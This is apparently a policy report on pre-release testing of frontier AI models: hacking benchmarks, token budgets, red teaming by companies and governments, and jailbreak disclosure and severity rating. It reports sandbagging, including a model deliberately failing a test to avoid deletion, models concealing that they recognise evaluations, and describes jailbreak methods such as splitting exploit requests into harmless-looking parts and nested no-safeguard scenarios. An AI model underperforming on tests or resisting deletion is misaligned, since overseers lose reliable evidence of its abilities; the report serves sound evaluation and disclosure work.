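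The budget should reflect what a serious attacker could spend. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those rates, an attempt using 100 million tokens would cost between $800 and $4,000 before discounts, depending on the mix of input and output. A criminal group that expects a large ransom could easily afford that. A limit of 2.5 million tokens would represent an attacker willing to spend at most $100.

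If testers set too small a budget, a dangerous model can score below the threshold. Its developer could then release it without an early government review. Banks and power companies would get no advance access to look for weaknesses in their systems, and some might first learn what the model can do when someone uses it to attack them.

If the test budget is too large, the government may label a model that adds little to the danger. The developer may then have to delay giving the model to partners, while officials spend time on an unnecessary review and defenders wait longer for a useful tool. With a large enough budget, almost every new model would get the label, and it would no longer help officials decide where to concentrate.

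The first mistake is usually worse because an attack may do permanent damage, while a delay is temporary. This favours a generous but not unlimited testing budget, especially as falling prices will make the same attack cheaper later. AISI is trying to find the smallest budget beyond which more computing does not help the model complete harder tasks, and to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

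The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that companies' own safety frameworks set thresholds at which a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. OpenAI defines a model as having "Critical" cyber capability if it can find unknown flaws and develop new exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Because the definition refers to well-protected systems, success on an undefended range is not enough to show that a model meets it.

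OpenAI therefore had to judge GPT-6 Astra's capability from several days of internal tests and from expert assessments. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out critical capability. By the time it released the model in September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. Acting on the earlier, uncertain finding was cautious, because the company could prepare stronger protections before it had a definite answer.

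### Should the benchmark be secret?

The main argument for keeping test tasks secret is that developers could train a model to pass or fail the ones they know. Slater's agents, for example, beat the public benchmarks with additional training and human expertise.

Secret tasks can also be more realistic. They could include an unpatched vulnerability or a technique that the NSA has seen a foreign government use, either of which would help attackers if published. Officials could also copy the layout of a real power company's network without revealing it to potential attackers.

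Keeping the tasks secret is difficult if the model runs on the developer's servers, because the developer could record every task the model receives. Officials would need to run the model on government computers or trust the developer not to look at the tasks.

Outsiders also cannot check a secret test. AISI published its finding that Mythos Preview had reached the limit of its narrow tests, so readers know not to trust scores at the top of that scale. If the classified benchmark had the same problem, or gave models far too small a token budget, no independent researcher could spot it.

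Developers also complain that if they cannot estimate a model's score, they don't know whether to plan for a review, when to promise the model to customers, or how much extra security to buy. Stanciuc reports that when the White House completed the framework in August, an official would not say which metrics would apply or how the government would disclose results.

Much of this conflict would disappear if the government kept the tasks secret but published the rules. It could state the token budget, the number of attempts, the kinds of attack and the score that counts, and release old tasks once they were no longer useful. Developers could then build similar tests without being able to train on the real one, and outside experts could at least point out a token budget that was too low.

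### When a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Signs that a model suspects a test may appear in its answers or written reasoning, or only in its internal activity. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

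An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for example whether it respects limits on its access. If the model behaves well because it suspects a test, the result may not predict what it will do in ordinary use. But a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought, so the 96% is not a rate of deception.

Anthropic has a narrower measure, in which an investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity and an AI judge then decides whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the figure as 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

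Neither figure comes from a hacking test, and neither shows that Mythos 5.2 hid its ability in one. In one respect, a model recognising that it is being tested is less of a problem in hacking tests. Testers openly instruct the model to attack, and it cannot complete a difficult intrusion just by guessing that the network is fake. A genuine success is therefore good evidence of ability even if the model suspects a test.

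A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might be *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out all the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. In the invented benchmark above, a model could solve six tasks, deliberately fail three others it could have solved, and stay below the threshold, and a larger token budget would not reveal this.

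Reading what the model writes may not reveal it either. IAPS cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Testers can look for odd patterns, such as failures on easier tasks than those the model has solved, or examine its internal activity if the developer allows it.

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that testers should design evaluations that assume a model may understand its situation and reason strategically. They recommend using game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others do, to work out when a model would gain by behaving differently under test. If a model prefers to avoid the restrictions that follow a high hacking score, it has an incentive to stay below the threshold. For a model that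 scores just below it, testers would then need evidence that the model was trying, as well as a record of its failures.

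## What does government testing add to red teaming by companies?

Developers test their own models far more than any government does. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company ran most of the tests on those models itself. Government testing is therefore worthwhile only if it finds flaws that everyone else has missed or produces more credible results. The public evidence that it does so is fairly good for tests of safeguards but weaker for tests of hacking ability, which companies and private laboratories already measure in detail.

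### From war games to chatbots

The US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s, when it modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour and a blue team represented the United States. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), which traces this history, contrasts red teaming with *penetration testing*, in which experts look for ways into a particular computer system. A red team works out how a particular adversary would attack, which might be by deceiving a receptionist rather than by attacking a server.

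Computer security borrowed the practice of red teaming, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended trying it on AI. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

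Red teaming a network has a clear result, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that with chatbots, red teaming increasingly also means provoking a model into undesired or incorrect answers. The developer usually decides which answers are undesired, through its usage policy. A company that tests its own chatbot can therefore influence the result by how it defines a failure.

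Security specialists and AI specialists also tend to miss different things. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) reviewed published work and found that traditional security teams reported covering more stages of an attack than AI teams did, but no paper described a traditional team exploiting an AI component. It recommends that AI teams also test the ordinary software around a model. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent supports this recommendation, because it combined two software flaws with a prompt injection.

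### What developers do before a release

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use, while Mythos 5.1 is only for vetted users and has looser restrictions on biology and hacking.

Anthropic tests Fable 5.1's safeguards with an automated system called rewind-attacker. An AI model without safeguards plays the part of a human red teamer and can send Fable 5.1 up to 400 requests. It is told when the safeguards block a request, and it can return to an earlier point and try something else. Each task has a goal that a program can check, such as encrypting a victim's files as ransomware does. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5 had.

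Anthropic also contracted outside testers. One of them, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. The security company Gray Swan ran its own automated attacker, which asked 100 harmful questions and 100 that could serve good or bad purposes. It got useful information on only two questions, both from the second set.

Another contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 write exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. It found no universal jailbreak but reported 11 possible successes. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that one was only a permitted repair. In the other ten, the testers had divided the work into requests that looked defensive or educational. Four of these ten sessions produced a working exploit, with a weaker AI model supplying the critical steps.

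Anthropic's policy allows each of those requests, and the company expects that models weaker than Fable 5.1 could produce comparable results. Anthropic may be right, but it was judging its own product when it decided that most of the possible problems the testers found were not problems. An independent grader might have agreed, and the public would have had more reason to accept that judgment.

As with Fable 5, the wording matters because Anthropic found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which it defines as one that is easy to find, easy to turn into an attack, and effective on many tasks. The outside testers' findings contribute to Anthropic's risk assessment, but Anthropic decides whether to launch after considering them.

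OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, after a similar process. Its staff first retried old jailbreaks, then tried systematic variations on them, and then searched automatically for new methods. Four private companies, SecureBio and Irregular ran the outside tests. OpenAI also required the model to pass behavioural tests before employees could use it.

All this goes into an internal report on the safeguards, which contains details that could help attackers. A committee called the Safety Advisory Group uses the report to make a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards are good enough for a public launch. The published system card is a summary that does not show whether anyone on the committee objected.

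Company testing can have real consequences. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its own test results, without any government order.

### How the three groups compare

| | Company teams | Outside evaluators | Government testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Potentially everything, including weights and training data | What the company grants, often a testing interface with some feedback from the filters | What the company grants; AISI and CAISI have received unprotected versions and details of safeguards |
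| Time | All through development and after release | Usually days or weeks | Months in AISI's 2025 work with OpenAI; up to 30 days under EO 14409 |
| Secret knowledge of attackers | Mostly limited to misuse of their own services | Little | Extensive at the NSA; other testers depend on what intelligence agencies share |
| Independence | None from the company | Partial, since many rely on the company for money and all rely on it for access | No need of the company's money, but exposed to political pressure |
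| Freedom to publish | The company decides | Depends on the agreement | AISI publishes results on named models; the NSA's benchmarking is classified |
| Power to delay a release | Yes, if the leadership agrees | None | None from the test itself |

Outside evaluators differ in how much they depend on the company. METR, a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do on their own, assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could carry out AI research (METR, 2026). It took no payment and had ten working days of access through Anthropic's interface, but it relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary of its assessment, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

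In an assessment like this, the assessor makes its own judgement, but the evidence it uses is much less independent. METR's findings agreed with Anthropic's, which is mildly reassuring, though agreement is more likely when both use the same company's data.

METR's November summary on Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026) refers readers to a separate, fuller assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. That assessment drew on much more internal information. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) uses it to dispute Anthropic's decision not to place the model in a higher risk category. He cites METR's estimate that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast. METR's deeper access gave outsiders evidence to use in challenging Anthropic's decision, but it did not give METR or anyone else authority over the release.

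People without any access to a model can judge only its documentation. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared that card with earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google. It assessed how transparent and verifiable the cards were, but did not test the models.

### Flaws that company teams had missed

The best evidence that government testers find flaws that companies miss comes from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI ran its full set of safety tests, including red teaming aimed at advanced hacking, and collected feedback from nearly 200 early partners, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). AISI then developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber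 attack tests*. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

OpenAI said it tested GPT-5.6's safeguards more intensively than those of any earlier release. It used over 700,000 hours of computing, the equivalent of running one A100 chip for about 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. AISI still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which summarised OpenAI's system card. The jailbreaks kept working over long tasks and did not seem to make the model less competent. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and added protections against them, but AISI expected more red teaming to find similar ones.

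So a huge automated search did not replace a small team of people with a different approach. However, AISI may have tested early versions whose problems OpenAI would have found and fixed later. If so, saying OpenAI missed them is too strong. The comparison is also one-sided, because nobody publishes a list of the flaws that company teams found and governments overlooked.

It is also unclear how much of AISI's success comes from being part of a government. A non-profit with the same staff and access might have done as well. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology requests, while the best models refused over 90%. Despite the report's title, SecureBio ran that part of the test only after OpenAI had given the model a limited release. OpenAI had more than one way to learn about the weakness, none of which required a state agency.

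Governments ought to be able to contribute secret knowledge of attackers that companies lack. Neither government has published a clear example of such knowledge exposing a flaw in an unreleased model. That is unsurprising given the secrecy, but outsiders therefore have to take this advantage mostly on trust.

Government testing has a better-documented benefit when people doubt a company's claims. Some critics dismissed Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview as publicity. According to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun called the reaction "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results. AISI's test gave people outside the company a reason to take the warnings seriously. The law firm CMS used the test in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* to answer the suspicion that the warnings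 were a publicity stunt. AISI had discovered no new flaw in the model, but banks and ministries no longer had to rely on Anthropic's word when deciding how worried to be.

### Where governments repeat existing work

Much of the testing of models' hacking ability overlaps. AISI, Irregular and the developers sometimes test the same model within a few weeks of each other. A government team that only ran another public benchmark would add very little.

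Companies may even be better at this kind of test. In one exercise, OpenAI's experts asked GPT-6 Astra to break into a widely used web browser with strong protections. They supervised the model for safety but could not give it ideas. The model could use up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. After 29 hours it had an attack that worked on a version of the browser without some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours.

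Irregular tested the same model and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two results do not necessarily conflict, since the targets and set-ups differed. But anyone who read only the outside evaluation would have underestimated the model, and a short government test could easily lead to the same mistake.

Some repetition is still useful, because a result deserves more confidence when two teams reach it by different methods. An agency with limited staff should probably repeat only the results on which a release depends, and spend the rest of its time on attacks that need unusual skill or secret information. This favours work on safeguards, where AISI has repeatedly found vulnerabilities that others missed.

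### The worry about delay and leaks

A developer competing with others loses money each week it delays releasing a finished model. The deadline for CAISI in OpenAI's June proposal reflects this concern. The industry is not agreed on the matter, however. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Under that system, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

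Testing need not delay a launch if it happens while the developer is still working on the model. METR completed its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before Anthropic released the model. But early testers don't see the final version, so they can miss flaws that appear later. They may also never learn whether a repair worked, as happened to AISI with GPT-5.5. A sensible compromise would be to do most of the testing early and reserve a few days at the end to check the repairs on the final version. This would still delay the launch, but by much less than starting all the testing once the model is finished.

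Testing also creates a risk of leaks. Thieves could steal the weights from a tester who holds a copy, or steal a report on a working jailbreak, which is valuable even without the model. Testers can avoid holding the weights by using the model on the developer's own servers, as METR did. Someone who broke into the tester's account might then misuse the model until the company closed the account, but could not steal the weights. Reports need protection even when testers don't hold the weights, and this includes reports by private testers.

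This answer does not cover secret tests on government computers, where the developer has to trust the government's security. Accidents are also a concern. Anthropic paused some outside evaluations of hacking ability after an incident during an AISI test, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

Still, fear of leaks doesn't fully explain how companies choose their testers. AISI tested Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had limited that model to selected US organisations. Anthropic then gave Mythos 5.1 to comparable American testers but not to AISI (TNW, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*), although AISI had not become obviously worse at keeping secrets.

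### What the law requires

No US federal law requires developers to test a frontier model before release. President Biden's executive order of 2023 required some developers to share the results of red-team safety tests with the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The main legal duties now come from the European Union and individual US states.

The EU's AI Act goes furthest. Since August 2025, it has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and to document that testing. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also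 examine models itself and restrict or recall them, but providers do not need its approval before release.

The Act does not specify who should do the adversarial testing. Companies can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which commits them to using qualified independent evaluators in addition to their own teams. They are exempt in some cases, for instance if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or if they have searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the code, while Meta has refused.

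The rules have at least changed how companies organise their testing. Anthropic uses outside evaluators under a compliance framework it wrote for rules including the EU code and California's law. It had worked with outside testers before either applied, so it might have used them anyway. The rules would do more to change testing at a company that cared less about safety.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, deals mainly with disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer could comply by truthfully reporting that none did. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million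 per violation, a small sum for companies of this size.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. Both laws rely on published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents, though New York's sets a shorter deadline for the reports. Both also define a frontier model by the computing used in training, with a threshold of 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's. A developer that reached the same ability with less computing could therefore fall outside both laws, even if its model was very good at hacking.

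None of these laws requires government testers to examine a company's model before release. The EU code comes closest to requiring outside testing, but private evaluators can do it.

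## How are flaws in a model reported and fixed?

None of these laws sets out what a tester should do after finding a flaw in a model. Ordinary software has a long-standing routine called *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. This depends on one company being responsible for the flaw and able to issue a patch, which is often not the case with a jailbreak.

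### The routine for ordinary software

Suppose a researcher discovers that a router accepts any password longer than 500 characters. She reports this privately to the manufacturer, whose security team reproduces the flaw and works out which versions have it. The flaw then gets an identifier from the CVE Program, which keeps a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so that everyone uses the same name for it. The identifier does not show how severe the flaw is, as speakers stressed at a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July. Security teams mostly rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The router flaw would score near the top, because anyone who can reach the login page can take over the router. The manufacturer then writes a patch and publishes a notice so that owners know to install it.

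Two international standards cover how manufacturers handle flaws. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports from outsiders and publishing notices, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers investigating and repairing flaws internally. CISA and the NSA have also advised companies on sorting reports, repairing flaws and assigning CVE identifiers, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*.

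Finders usually set a deadline, because a manufacturer that can keep a flaw secret indefinitely has little reason to hurry. The usual limit is 90 days, though a finder may extend it when a patch is nearly ready. If several manufacturers' products have the same flaw, or a manufacturer doesn't answer, the finder can ask a coordinator for help. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done this work since 1988, according to its *CVD Guide*.

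People who look for flaws also need legal protection, because their work can resemble hacking. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) discusses the struggle for a safe harbour from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, so many promise in their disclosure policies not to.

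### Finding someone to tell

Many AI companies make it difficult even to report a flaw. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a survey of AI vendors' disclosure policies, reports that 36% of vendors had no channel for reports and only 18% mentioned AI security.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers that offer a definite route for reporting jailbreaks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Any disclosure programmes at Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks but accept ordinary security problems, such as a way into other users' accounts. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper e-mailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Both authors report jailbreaks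 themselves, so the paper gives only the reporters' side.

Google says it has no such programme because fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". That may justify not promising a quick fix, but it's hardly a reason to refuse reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest another motive, which is that a written record that a company knew of a danger could help someone who later sues it for negligence.

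OpenAI and Anthropic run *bug bounties*, programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws, which cover jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers have to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to disclose even repaired jailbreaks without the company's consent. Neither company's terms clearly allow a researcher to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Secrecy is sensible while a jailbreak still works, but permanent secrecy removes the pressure that a disclosure deadline puts on the company to fix it. A researcher who refuses to sign may also have no safe way to report a flaw, because looking for harmful answers breaks most developers' usage policies, and a developer's promise not to sue over security research may not cover jailbreaks.

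Anthropic's newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it at a time coordinated with Anthropic, and report it to other companies. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to the US government's action against Fable 5 in June. If they are right, outside pressure improved disclosure, but only for the kind of jailbreak that led to the government's action.

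### Confirming the flaw and naming it

Jailbreaks can be harder to reproduce than programming errors, which a security team can usually reproduce by repeating the finder's steps. A jailbreak may work on only one attempt in ten, and the company may have changed the model since the report. In *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), developers said they need to know the model's version and how the user reached it, for example through a website or inside another company's product. Most of the 12 reporting systems in the paper's survey had a field for only the model's name or left these details to an open text box. The number of fields also varied, with 7 in OpenAI's security form and 53 in one from the research organisation MITRE.

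It is also unclear which AI flaws should get a CVE identifier. In October 2025 a working group showed the CVE Board (2025) a draft guide on this, covering prompt injection and other problems. The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. An article on NVIDIA's developer site argues against giving identifiers to models. It argues that a model that reveals its training data in response to a carefully crafted input is behaving as expected, so the surrounding system has to provide the protection.

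CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent combined software flaws with a prompt injection. The software flaws are easy to catalogue, and an entry for the product could cover the injection. The underlying model's tendency to follow instructions in text it reads is harder to catalogue, because it is a matter of degree and there is no particular version in which it ends.

NVIDIA's argument is a good guide to where many of the repairs belong, but it is a less convincing reason to leave jailbreaks without names. Without a shared name, two companies may not realise they are dealing with the same jailbreak. The CVE Program's latest scheme for AI companies, the *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, doesn't help with this. It would let the companies assign identifiers to flaws they find in other suppliers' software.

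### How serious is a jailbreak?

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) mainly scores damage to computer systems, such as stolen data or a service that stops working. A chatbot can explain how to make a nerve agent without causing any such damage, so the score reflects little of the danger.

Anthropic has drafted a separate scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes it as explicitly modelled on CVSS and notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies helping to draft it. Assessors score a jailbreak on four points:

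- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of it

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but can't lower it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0, whatever its other scores.

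A jailbreak's severity level depends on when someone assesses it. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. This is reasonable for one model, but awkward when a jailbreak works on several. The draft counts comparable public tools as part of what attackers already have. If that includes a rival's jailbroken model, each company could cite the other's weakness to argue that its own matters less.

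In June the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed different criteria in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). They also cover how widely a jailbreak works, what it unlocks and how many people could use it, but add whether it keeps working when a model acts as an agent over a long task. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, which grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, 2026). The Forum's system remains a proposal, so two companies can still give the same jailbreak very different ratings.

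Companies also grade reports of flaws in their own models, often by unpublished rules, and they benefit from a low grade. The Fable 5 dispute shows what can happen without an accepted independent measure. Researchers at Amazon and other companies had reportedly jailbroken the model. Anthropic described the result as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while officials stressed that a highly credible partner had reported it. The Commerce Department imposed export controls before the two sides had agreed on how serious it was. With an agreed scale, both sides would still have had to make their own decisions, but they would have had something more specific to argue about.

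### Repairing the weakness and not just the example

A software patch can remove a flaw such as a faulty password check in a router. A jailbreak is harder to remove, because a model learns from examples which requests to refuse. CNAS points out that no model generalises perfectly from its examples, so every model will fail to refuse some harmful requests.

If a filter recognises only the exact wording of a reported attack, an attacker can get past it by rephrasing, so developers have to train the filter on many variations. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more optimistic than Google about how long such repairs take, saying that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both views may be right, since developers could block one class quickly and still need years to make models robust in general.

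Anthropic's draft scale lets assessors raise the rating of a jailbreak that has no quick fix, because attackers can use it for longer. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, considers whether a fix is feasible when it decides whether to warn a developer before publishing. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* generally promises advance notice of security vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks, but it defines these as flaws for which a specific technical fix exists. Transluce decides case by case for problems such as flattery or manipulation. This makes some sense, because keeping a flaw secret achieves little if nobody will fix it in the meantime. But if a jailbreak helps with weapons and can't be fixed quickly, secrecy may be the only protection left.

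### What to publish

Publishing a flaw in a router lets owners know there is a patch to install. Users of a hosted model have nothing to install, but they might still want to know how often its safeguards fail, and other developers need enough detail to check their own models. A report can meet both needs without including a prompt that anyone can copy.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that non-disclosure agreements cover full prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a reasonable delay. When a system is publicly available, Transluce will usually wait no more than 60 days after telling the developer before disclosing a flaw, unless both agree to an extension and the developer is making a real effort to fix it. Even then, Transluce may withhold some of the attacks, which keeps them from attackers and lets it test the repair on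 examples the developer hasn't seen.

Flaws in open-weight models are harder to handle because some copies will always remain unrepaired. Transluce may permanently withhold dangerous details about these models. But even general descriptions can help attackers. According to CNAS, the automated jailbreaking method that AISI published in February started a new era in which jailbreaks are easier to find. Defenders learned about the method at the same time as attackers, and keeping it secret would not have stopped others from inventing something similar.

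### One jailbreak, several developers

A single jailbreak prompt can work on many companies' models, perhaps because the companies train them in similar ways. In January 2025, CERT/CC published a note on a jailbreak of one product that used questions about a period in history (CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025)). Three months later, it published a note on two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' services with almost no change in wording. One asked the model to imagine a scenario, and then a second scenario inside it where no safeguards applied. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight affected services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

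CERT/CC notified most of the companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published its note on 25 April. Most had 50 days to respond, but X had 17. Six of the seven companies in the note's list of responses had sent no statement, so a coordinator evidently can't make companies answer its warnings. The seventh, DeepSeek, called the problem a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not an architectural vulnerability. Elsewhere in the note, CERT/CC reports that various companies had made statements and changed their services, which doesn't fit the list very well. It rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, but warned that the risk was greater because they worked on so many systems.

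Companies can also warn one another. In March 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about jailbreaks, other flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the six participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use this information only for safety and security, for example to improve filters or test their own models. According to the forum's *Progress Update*, they have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, and the forum plans to try sharing with developers that are not members.

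The forum says this has led to concrete improvements, but it gives no figures, and outsiders can't see what members exchange. Sharing has not made members' defences equally strong. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google, a participant, broke for under $300 in July 2026, while models from two other participants withstood attacks costing far more. Grok 4.5, from outside the group, broke for $24 in its weakest subject. An attacker can choose the least protected model that is capable enough for the task, so companies probably need to share defences as well as attacks. Alongside the results, FAR.AI published a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already use.

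Outside researchers have proposed a more open system. In a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and co-authors called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and a way to pass each report to everyone affected. The FLARE-AI tool is an attempt to build part of this system. A researcher answers at least six questions, and the tool produces a machine-readable report and sends it to the developers, coordinators and databases the researcher selects. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, specialists at CERT/CC will review reports they receive through the tool and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies.

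FLARE-AI saves researchers from filling in a dozen forms, but developers can still ignore the reports. Sending a working jailbreak to many organisations also makes it more likely to leak. Longpre and colleagues reduce this risk by not keeping a central store of reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would grade jailbreaks, notify all affected developers at once and publish how long each one took to fix them. That would put some pressure on slow companies, provided the developers agreed to take part.

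AI companies do not always coordinate their disclosures, even when they learn of a problem at the same time. In late July 2026, the testing company Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached outside systems during its tests. Irregular considered this a single issue, but the companies disclosed it separately over seven weeks (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

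### A jailbreak on day 10

Suppose a company called Alder gives the US government a new hosted model for 30 days under EO 14409. Alder plans to give the model to a group of banks on day 30 and to the public two months later. On day 10, a government tester finds a universal jailbreak that makes the model write working exploits. The tester then finds that the same jailbreak works on a model that a rival, Birch, released last spring.

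Birch's problem is more urgent than Alder's because anyone can already use Birch's model. A tester who thinks only about the model under review might overlook this.

| Who should hear | When | What the present rules provide |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | Day 10 | The order has no duty to report model flaws, though Alder's agreement with the government may |
| Birch | Day 10 | The order has no such duty, and its confidentiality conditions may limit what the tester can say |
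| Other leading developers | Within days, after a check of whether their models are affected | Frontier Model Forum members may share the jailbreak with one another |
| The banks | Before day 30, if the flaw remains | The order has no duty to warn them |
| The public | After repairs or an agreed delay, without the prompt | The order has no duty to publish |

Telling Birch is legally awkward because Alder gave the government access on condition that it protect Alder's secrets, and the tester may have used details of Alder's filters to build the jailbreak. The safest course is to reproduce the attack on Birch's public service and send Birch only the prompt and its model's answers, without mentioning Alder. Even this could reveal something about Alder's filters if the prompt is tailored to them, so the agreement should settle in advance what the tester can share. The tester may also need permission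 to attack Birch's model. If the tester works for CAISI and Birch is one of the five companies that have signed agreements with it, the tester probably has that permission.

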